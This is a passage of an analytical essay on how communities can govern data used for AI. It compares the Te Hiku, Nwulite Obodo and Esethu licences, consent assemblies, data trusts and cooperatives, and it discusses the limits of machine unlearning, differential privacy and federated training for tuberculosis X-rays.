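*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes a licence that the South African company Lelapa AI developed with partners, including the transcription company Way With Words. Lelapa AI wanted to favour a narrower group than the Nwulite Obodo licence does, because power is also unequal among developing countries. Anyone may use the data for research, but commercial users need a separate agreement, which only non-African companies pay for.

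A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if Africans hold the largest share of it. The first test looks easy to exploit, because a foreign company could probably meet it by setting up a subsidiary in Johannesburg.

The first dataset contains ten hours of isiXhosa, a South African language with about eight million native speakers, recorded by eight people who were paid to read government magazine articles aloud. Rajab and colleagues then trained a multilingual model from Meta on part of the data. Its word error rate fell from 35.6 to 31.0 percent on recordings of two speakers who were not in the training data. The gain is useful, but a foreign company that refuses to pay can still use Meta's original model with only slightly worse results.

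The income is supposed to pay for more recordings. Rajab and colleagues project growth from ten hours to 893 in a year, but their stated assumptions do not seem to produce that figure. They start with monthly income equal to 1 percent of what the first ten hours cost, rising by 20 percent each quarter. Over a year, that totals 3 × (1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.728) = 16.1 percent of the original cost, enough for less than two more hours at the same price. Another 883 hours would cost 88.3 times the original sum, or the income from about 550 customers who all started paying in the first month.

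Lelapa AI's announcement, *A Global First*, says foreign companies will "pay it forward", but neither the announcement nor the paper reports any income so far. Under the contract, all income would go to one of the parties, which must spend it on more datasets in isiXhosa or, if the parties agree, in another African language. Speakers benefit through paid recording work and perhaps better software, but the published parts of the contract give them no vote on how to spend the money.

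### Who holds the authority

In all three projects, people chose for themselves whether to record their voices, and the community added conditions on what happened afterwards. Most research codes allow communities to supplement individual consent in this way. The projects went further in some ways, because a village's permission usually covers only the start of a study.

The three projects differ in who makes decisions after the recording. Te Hiku has the strongest claim to speak for a community, since it belongs to five tribes with their own trustees. But 84 percent of the tribes' members live outside the Far North, and many Māori speakers belong to other tribes. Te Hiku can reasonably speak for its own archive and the Far North's way of speaking, but less clearly for the Māori language as a whole. Its objection to Whisper did not depend on that broader authority, because it could point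 out that nobody had asked for permission even if it could not grant permission itself.

Each speaker in the Kenyan dataset accepted its licence, which community representatives helped choose, and a research centre at Maseno University looks after the data. The dataset's page does not explain how the representatives were selected. Half the speakers were under 30 and none was over 60, whereas Te Hiku began by asking its elders. The five million people who share the language have no council to decide for them, so by Weijer and Emanuel's test a developer can consult them but cannot obtain their collective consent.

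For isiXhosa, the contract leaves decisions with the companies and their partners. Rajab and colleagues say their framework keeps ownership with native-speaking communities, but they recruited speakers through networks of recording contractors and an open call, and they describe no body of isiXhosa speakers that could refuse a customer. The arrangement is closer to a company promising to reinvest its income in the language than to community ownership, though it is still better than what most speech companies offer.

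### Consent by assembly

Developers collect most data for AI from websites and hospital archives, and often no group exists that could speak for the people whose data they use. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Lin Kyi and three colleagues propose forming such a group by lottery.

The proposal is modelled on the citizens' assembly, which Ireland has used to discuss same-sex marriage and abortion. A company or regulator would submit a written request describing the data, the purpose and the likely effects. A neutral organiser, perhaps the data protection authority, would then invite a random sample of people. Ordinary assemblies usually send 10,000 to 30,000 invitations. A second lottery among those who accept would choose 30 to 200 members who resemble the population in age, gender and education, and perhaps also in how much they care about privacy.

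Assembly members would hear from the company and from independent lawyers and engineers. They would discuss the request in small groups with a facilitator, then accept it, accept it with conditions or refuse it. Each assembly would consider a purpose, such as training image generators, because a separate assembly for every company would be unworkable. New members would reconsider the question when the technology or the law changed.

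Nobody has tested this proposal, which Kyi and colleagues call speculative design. They had an outside expert on assemblies check how realistic their examples were. They also cite evidence that ordinary citizens' assemblies tend to reach agreement. In one study, three-quarters of the proposed policies had the support of more than 90 percent of members.

They suggest that an assembly's recommendation should go forward only if at least 75 percent of members support it. In an assembly of 100, 74 members could therefore want to refuse a company's request without producing a recommendation. The outcome would then depend on the default. The remaining 26 members could let the company use the data if use is allowed unless an assembly refuses, while 26 members could block it if use requires approval. Requiring approval is closer to what consent normally means and protects minorities better, but a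 group that makes up 5 percent of the population would still hold only about five of the 26 votes needed to block a request.

### An assembly on generative AI

Kyi and colleagues give the example of a start-up that offers to pay several online platforms for photographs their users have uploaded, so that it can train a model to generate new ones. The users had ticked a box allowing the platforms to share data with third parties, before anyone expected such models. Some users have deleted their accounts, and many photographs show people who never had one. After a public outcry, the platforms ask for an assembly.

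The data protection authority invites both users and non-users, since both may appear in the pictures. It also convenes a second assembly of women and racialised people, whom AI systems have often harmed. The start-up and the platforms explain their plans, and independent experts describe the risks. The general assembly refuses, mainly because the original consent could not have covered a technology users did not know about. The start-up may try again with images uploaded since people learned about generative AI.

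This example is easier than one in which the assembly agrees, because a refusal works like a village's veto. Agreement would have replaced the consent of people the platforms could not find. Kyi and colleagues want individuals to be able to opt out of an assembly's decision, but that would help very few people here. A woman in the background of a stranger's holiday photograph, for example, could opt out only if she learned that the photograph exists.

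The platforms could avoid much of this by asking the users they can still contact and leaving out pictures that show other people. The start-up would get fewer images and perhaps a worse model, but photographs can be left out of the project, whereas the mosquitoes in Bana could not be kept away from individual residents. An assembly would be more useful for setting these conditions than for consenting on behalf of people who cannot be reached.

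Repeated requests are another risk. Suppose the company's request is unpopular, but because members are drawn by lot, one assembly in five would approve it. If the company asks five assemblies, the chance that at least one approves is 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). The organisers could require a real change in the proposal, or a gap of several years, before hearing it again.

Kyi and colleagues recognise that their idea fits poorly with European law, which requires specific consent from each person. They suggest that an assembly could instead recommend default settings that people then accept or change. They also suggest that lawmakers might eventually make an assembly's decision a legal ground for using data. Changeable defaults leave individual consent in place, but the new legal ground could allow a company to use people's data without their agreement, which would be compulsion.

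### Social licences, trusts and cooperatives

The GovLab, a research centre at New York University, has developed a toolkit for what it calls social licensing. The term comes from industries such as mining, where a company may hold every permit and still find that local people will not tolerate it. For data, this means asking a community which later uses of the data it would accept, recording the answers, and writing them into the contracts under which others get the data.

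In the X-ray example, the hospitals could write residents' conditions, such as free use of the model in local clinics, into their contract with the company. If the company broke those terms, the hospitals could sue, but a hospital that depended on the company's software might choose not to. The residents probably could not sue unless the contract gave them that right, so the terms would protect them better if a residents' group could enforce them too.

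In a data trust, people place their data, or their rights over it, under the control of trustees who have a legal duty to act in their interests, much as trustees manage money for a child. The trustees negotiate with developers, can refuse them, and enforce the terms of use. Tarkowski thinks the Nwulite Obodo licence needs a trusted institution to manage access and make sure users keep to its terms. A data trust could fill that role.

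People who join a data cooperative elect its board and vote on its main rules, as members of a farming cooperative do. If 10,000 of the 40,000 X-ray patients joined one, it could offer developers their images on agreed terms. It would have no authority over the other 30,000 patients.

Trusts and cooperatives avoid the main objection to letting a council decide, because their members choose to delegate the decision, as some people do to an elder. Joining is also a kind of broad consent, so members need to understand how the organisation makes decisions and be able to leave.

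Joining a cooperative does not solve the problem of genomes and other data that also concern relatives who have not joined. In a cooperative of 10,000 members, if only 200 attend the annual meeting, 101 votes could decide a licence for everyone. A developer who dislikes the cooperative's terms may also go to a hospital in the next district. Trade unions face the same problem, and they manage it partly by organising across a whole industry. A hospital could close the easiest way around the cooperative by giving it sole power to license its members' images.

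### Participation after the decision

A common objection to all these schemes is that they let organisations present a decision they have already made as the community's choice. Critics call this participation washing. Organisers can steer people without lying, by choosing who attends, what the options are and who explains them.

In the Dholuo project, it is hard to tell how far the community chose the licence itself. *Common Voice*, Maseno University's announcement of a workshop there, states that the Dholuo community "has been chosen" to help create and pilot a community-centred licence, so the organisers had settled on that kind of licence before the workshop began. Melissa Omino, who facilitated the workshop, co-wrote the Nwulite Obodo licence, which the dataset's makers later adopted. The Mozilla Foundation, which ran the pilot with the university, also helped fund Okorie and Omino's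 work, as did Meta, the kind of company the licence would charge.

None of this shows that anyone manipulated the participants. Omino knew more about the options than almost anyone they could have asked, and the licence may well have been the best one for them. Okorie found at workshops that many people in African language technology were using open licences "without fully understanding them". But the community's choice would be easier to accept as free if a facilitator with no stake in the outcome had presented the alternatives, including not making a dataset.

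In reply to the objection, Okorie's experience also suggests that a workshop with a limited set of options is better than a grant condition that nobody discussed. If nobody asks the community, someone else decides, and in African language work that is often the funder. Tarkowski reports that funders typically require CC0.

Kyi and colleagues offer a different defence for assemblies. They cite research in which members saw through attempts by powerful groups to frame the question, and they would have a regulator or an independent organisation run the process. This helps, but their other example shows a remaining difficulty. In an imagined assembly on website tracking, some members suspect that collecting data to improve a site's design is really meant to deliver more advertising. Companies and experts correct them, and the assembly agrees to the tracking by default, with limits on experiments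 and addictive designs. An observer could not tell whether the members had learned something true or the companies had simply been persuasive.

One test of community control is whether people ever refuse, and what happens when they do. Public meetings in Kilifi, for example, refused some of the chiefs' nominees. Before an assembly or licensing workshop meets, its organisers could publish what they would do if participants refused. If a company has already bought the computers, hired the staff and announced the launch date, the assembly is probably there only to approve the project.

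### Four tests

The existing licences and the proposals can be compared on whether there is an identifiable community, whether the decision-making body is accountable to the community, whether an individual can withdraw, and how much power that body has over later use of the data.

| | Community | Who decides, and to whom they answer | An individual's way out | Power over later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
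| Te Hiku Media | Five iwi | An organisation with trustees for the iwi | Need not record; withdrawal unclear | Case-by-case access, with banned uses |
| Nwulite Obodo licence, for Dholuo | About five million speakers | A university centre, advised by representatives | Need not record; licence irrevocable | Benefits from rich countries; licence ends on breach |
| Esethu licence, for isiXhosa | About eight million native speakers | Companies, under a contract | Need not record; withdrawal unclear | Permission for commercial use |
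| Consent assembly | Everyone the data may affect | Members drawn by lot, convened by a regulator | Opt-out, for those who know | Conditions, and a new assembly after changes |
| Social licence | Whoever takes part | The organisation holding the data | Depends on the contract | Whatever the contract includes |
| Data trust | People who place data in it | Trustees with a legal duty to them | Can leave, if the terms allow | Trustees can refuse developers |
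| Data cooperative | Its members | A board the members elect | Can leave | Members or their board can refuse developers |

Te Hiku does best among the existing schemes because a recognisable community owns the organisation that makes the decisions and keeps the data. This is hard to copy, because a new organisation could adopt the licence quickly but would not yet have earned its community's trust. Te Hiku had been broadcasting to its own people for more than twenty years before it built a speech model, so they had reason to trust it with their voices.

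The Nwulite Obodo licence is easier to copy than Te Hiku's approach, but the community loses control sooner. Once someone has the data, neither the speakers nor the centre at Maseno can stop a use they come to dislike, as long as the user keeps to the terms. Te Hiku can still refuse the next request, and since it runs the tools itself, it may also be able to stop serving a customer.

Trusts and cooperatives look good in theory, partly because their members choose to join them. But they work only for people who have joined and whose data a company can separate from everyone else's. Unlike cooperatives, assemblies can consider people nobody can find. Because those people are the least able to opt out, an assembly can much more easily justify refusing on their behalf than consenting.

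The existing licences are weakest on individual withdrawal. A speaker can decline to be recorded, but the published terms include no procedure for removing her voice after release. The Dholuo project records each contributor's name and a speaker code, so the centre could probably find her clips and delete its own copy. It could also ask known users to delete theirs, and the ban on passing the dataset on should keep that list fairly short. Promising to do this would take little effort, and the consent form is the natural place for the promise.

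## What a community can still control after a model is trained

Deleting a speaker's recordings from the Dholuo dataset would not change a model that a developer had already trained on them. Each training example slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the finished model runs without the dataset. Arizona State University could return the remaining Havasupai blood because it was still in a freezer, but a developer cannot return one speaker's share of a model because the weights combine the effects of her recordings with those of everyone else's.

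### Retraining and machine unlearning

The reliable remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without her data, which is probably practical for some health models. Suppose the company in the X-ray example has trained on the 35,200 patients who did not object, and 200 of them withdraw over the following year. The company could collect the requests and retrain every three months, so four training runs would cover all 200. A licence could require this and require the company to stop using the older versions.

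Retraining a large language model after every request to remove data would cost too much. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) gives this cost as one reason for interest in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data without full retraining. The other main reason is privacy laws such as the GDPR, which give people a right to have their data erased. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) cites a strict definition of success by Cao and Yang, which requires the result to be statistically identical to a model retrained without the data. Approximate unlearning, as *MUBox* (2025) defines it, only requires the result to be close to the retrained model.

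Most methods for removing information from a language model train the finished model a little further, for example by reversing the usual training step so that the model gets worse at reproducing the unwanted text. The model may then stop giving the information when asked directly but still contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites tests in which such models leaked the information when testers rephrased a question or translated it into another language. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) recovered private information from the scores a model gives to possible next words, without any further training. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) points out that the standard tests use only straightforward questions, so a method can pass them without removing anything.

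In September 2026, Xu, Du and colleagues concluded in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that the evidence still cannot show that data has been removed once a model is connected to outside stores of information or updated later. These findings concern language models, and an X-ray classifier might behave differently. Still, a community that accepts unlearning instead of retraining should ask for tests by people who tried hard to recover the data.

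*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) also separates two tasks that are both called "unlearning", undoing the effect of particular training examples and removing a concept or behaviour. A speaker who withdraws her voice recordings wants their effect on the model undone. A tribe that wants a chatbot to stop speculating about its ancestry wants a change in behaviour, which deleting its members' records may not achieve, because the model could have learned the same thing from published papers. *Position* (2026) warns that using one term for both tasks makes it unclear whether a developer claims that its model matches one retrained without the data, or only that the model follows a rule about what it may output. A licence should state which of these standards the developer must meet.

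Retraining a model without the withdrawn data can harm the people who stay in, even when it is done perfectly. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that, for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few contributors can reconstruct nearly all the training data. In a simpler case, a clinic publishes the exact median age of its tuberculosis patients and recalculates it after each withdrawal. An attacker who had added ten invented patients aged 110 could withdraw them one at a time, and the falling median would reveal the ages of real patients near the middle of the list. Processing withdrawals in batches would give the attacker fewer versions to compare.

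Removing data also does not give anyone control over how others use the model. *The Continuity Trap in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues) argues that deleting a training record does not restore a person's standing to object to what the deployed model does.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Retraining and unlearning help only while someone still controls the weights. Once a developer releases the weights publicly, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer. The developer can publish a corrected version and take down the old one, but people who already have the old one can keep using it. The owner can sue users who break the licence, if anyone can find them, but lawsuits can't remove every copy. A community that agrees to a public release has in practice given up its own and its members' ability to withdraw, even if the consent form promises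 it.

Published datasets are also hard to recall. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the search histories of 650,000 users without their names. The New York Times soon identified one of them and AOL took the file down, but *Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018) reports that copies were still online twelve years later. Cell lines grown from donated samples pose a similar problem. Adebamowo and colleagues note that these can renew themselves indefinitely, so a donor's right to withdraw means little once laboratories around the world have them.

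Sharing data only with approved researchers lowers the risk but does not remove it. UK Biobank, a large store of British volunteers' health data, reviews applicants and requires them to sign detailed agreements. Its de-identified data nevertheless appeared for sale on commercial platforms abroad in April 2026 (Inoue and Viberg Johansson, 2026, *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*). Segerdahl (2026), in *Health data infrastructures require more continuous governance*, reports that the listings were removed as soon as they were discovered and thinks it unlikely that anyone was harmed. That may be right, but removing the listings does not delete the seller's copy of the data. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report, UK Biobank will reopen access in phases, with stricter checks on researchers and their institutions and more active monitoring.

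### What differential privacy leaves open

A developer might answer that withdrawal matters less if the model reveals nothing about anyone in the data. Differential privacy is the most rigorous form of this promise. It is a mathematical standard that an analysis can meet by adding carefully measured random noise. Let *D* and *D′* be datasets that differ in one person's data, *M* the analysis with its noise, and *S* any set of possible results. The analysis is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every *S*,

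Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy and less accuracy. If ε = 0.1, one person's data can make any result at most 10.5 percent more likely, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. A result that had a 20 percent chance without a patient's X-ray has at most a 22.1 percent chance with it.

Differential privacy would solve one problem with Kenya's health data, which is that a rise in a clinic's count of HIV patients from 41 to 42 can reveal a newcomer. At ε = 0.1, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 patients. That hides the newcomer and makes the small clinic's count nearly useless, but it would hardly affect a county total in the thousands. The privacy loss adds up, so ten such analyses of the same records can bring the total ε to 1. Someone has to track that total and refuse requests once it reaches a limit, which a community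 body could set. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency, gives advice on checking such guarantees.

The guarantee weakens quickly for groups. To compare a dataset with one that differs in *k* people, change one person at a time. Each change can multiply the probability by up to e^ε, so after *k* changes the limit is e^(*k*ε). For ε = 0.1:

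| People in the group (*k*) | *k*ε | Most a result's probability can multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 times |
| 100 | 10 | About 22,000 times |
| 200 | 20 | About 485 million times |

Suppose 200 of the X-rays come from one village. Without them, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the company's published results will single out the village as a tuberculosis hotspot. Multiplying that chance by 485 million gives about 485, far above the maximum probability of 1, so the guarantee does nothing to prevent the village from being singled out, though it may not be. Nissim and colleagues give a rule of thumb that protection is meaningful for groups of up to about 1/ε people (10 here) and almost absent from about 10/ε (100 here).

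The company could choose a smaller ε. Bringing *k*ε down to 1 for the village would require ε = 0.005, which adds noise of about 283 patients to any count. A total for 35,200 patients would still be useful with that much noise, but the village's own figures would be worthless. Protecting the whole district in the same way would require noise of about 50,000 patients, more than the number of patients in the data. Nobody, including the district's own health officers, could then learn its tuberculosis rate.

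Differential privacy deliberately allows learning about a group. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe its aim as "learning nothing about an individual while learning useful information about a population". They give the example of a smoker whose insurance costs more after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. They do not count this as a leak, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without his data.

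Differential privacy limits how much a result can depend on any one person's data. Nissim and colleagues argue that a person can't expect more privacy than they would have by staying out, since they can't stop others from taking part. That is fair to one person, but a community's veto does stop others from taking part. Differential privacy can therefore approximate the effect of one person's refusal but not a community's. A differentially private study of Havasupai ancestry could still have reported that the tribe came from Asia.

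### Keeping the data and the model within reach

A community keeps more control if the weights stay on a server it has some control over. In a managed service, a hospital sends an X-ray to the server and gets back a score without receiving the model. Whoever runs the server can refuse a customer, replace the model or switch it off, as Te Hiku may be able to do with its speech tools. If a company runs the server, the community shares these powers only if a contract provides for it. The terms of service should prohibit customers from collecting the output for their own use, as Te Hiku's licence does, and the operator should watch for unusual traffic.

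The data can also stay in a secure local environment, where approved researchers log in to computers run by a hospital or ministry and take away only their results. The Global Health Network, which supports health research across many countries, promotes this approach as "collaborative data sovereignty". It argues, among other things, that institutions that keep their data must develop the skills to use them. Keeping the files local also makes it much harder for researchers to sell them. But a trained model is itself a result. If a developer exports its weights, much of what could be learned from the data leaves with them, so the people who check exports need a separate rule for models.

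Federated training goes further by sending the model to the data. *Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health* describes a cycle in which a central server sends the same starting model to several hospitals, and each trains it on its own records and returns only the changed weights. The server combines these, usually by averaging, and sends out the improved model for another round.

A hospital can refuse the next round of federated training, but it cannot take back what it contributed to earlier rounds. The server also ends up with a complete model, which its owner could sell or release. Adebamowo and colleagues write, "Locality answers a transfer question; it does not answer a purpose question." Patients X-rayed for a cough did not agree to help build a product, even if the images never left the hospital. Federated training still needs their consent or a justified waiver, and any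 community authorisation that a central dataset would have required.

### Federated tuberculosis screening in eight African countries

Fabila, Garrucho and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning in low-resource settings*, tested federated learning with hospitals and research centres in eight African countries, training a model to recognise tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Their early tests suggested that a site needed more than 600 images to train a good model alone. Only Nigeria had that many, with 1,726, while Senegal had 98. Most of the single-site models classified nearly every patient the same way. On its own test images, the Nigerian model detected 90 percent of tuberculosis cases and correctly cleared 85 percent of the other patients. On images from Mozambique, those figures fell to 67 and 26 percent. After 20 rounds of training, the federated model performed better across the sites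 than any single-site model.

This is evidence that hospitals can benefit from each other's data without pooling them, but it is limited. The team kept 10 percent of each site's images for testing, which is about 20 for Mozambique, so a few images could change those percentages a lot. Ghana and The Gambia had no stored X-rays for training. The team gave both sites parts of a public dataset from researchers in Qatar, Bangladesh and Malaysia, so the results are not evidence about Ghanaian or Gambian patients. The team also did not train a model on pooled images for comparison, which would have shown how much accuracy the hospitals lost by keeping their data.

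Connections failed often, and the software needed an open connection throughout training and could not always resume after a failure. It also had no built-in way to verify who was connected, so an outsider might have joined the training or intercepted updates. *Localized AI for stroke care in LMICs* expects federated training to cope with patchy internet because sites can train offline and synchronise later. These failures suggest that this depends on the software, and *Surviving the Edge* (2026) also treats unreliable African networks as a serious obstacle. Hospitals with paper records would have to digitise them before training.

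Some institutions did not want to share even model updates because they feared losing control of their data. Fabila and colleagues list this as resistance to be overcome with pilot projects that show researchers the benefits. But the fear was reasonable, because attackers might extract patient information from updates, as Fabila and colleagues warn, and a hospital cannot retrieve an update once the server has averaged it with the others. They mention no decision by patients or their communities, so the control that local storage preserved belonged to the institutions.

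AFRICAI-RI, a larger project with European Union funding, plans to use federated training for tuberculosis and pneumonia at ten African sites. BIGR's *AFRICAI-RI* (2025), from one of the project's technical leaders, explains that images will stay at each site, while a central node will hold a data catalogue and its own archive. The description leaves open who will own the finished models and who could refuse a use of them, which will matter more to patients than where the images are stored.

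### Contracts that someone checks

A server's operator can change the rules at any time, so a community needs its conditions in a contract. In the X-ray example, the contract could forbid the company from releasing the weights and require it to log which images went into each version. It could also set the retraining dates and require the council's agreement to any new purpose. An auditor could then compare the log with the list of patients who had withdrawn and check that the old versions were no longer in use.

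An auditor cannot prove that no employee kept a copy, which is one reason to keep the number of people with access small. The UK Biobank case also suggests that compliance with signed agreements needs active checking. Inoue and Viberg Johansson argue that audit logs and secure environments work only if an institution is accountable for what happens after it grants access. For the X-rays, that could mean that both the hospitals and the company must answer to patients for a leak.

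Checking every reuse would be slow and expensive, so Adebamowo and colleagues propose a new review only when something important changes. Triggers include commercial use, transfer abroad, results likely to include claims about a group, and steps that are hard to reverse. The researcher or developer would write a page or two on whether the new use still fits what people agreed to or expected, and reviewers could disagree. Under this rule, H3Africa's access committee would probably have needed a new review before approving the study of population history and languages that used genomes from Ghana and Burkina Faso.

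The proposal rests on illustrative cases, and nobody has shown that reviewers would apply its triggers consistently. Its timing is useful, though, because training a model is hard to reverse and reviewers would see the request before the first training run, when a refusal can still keep the data out entirely.
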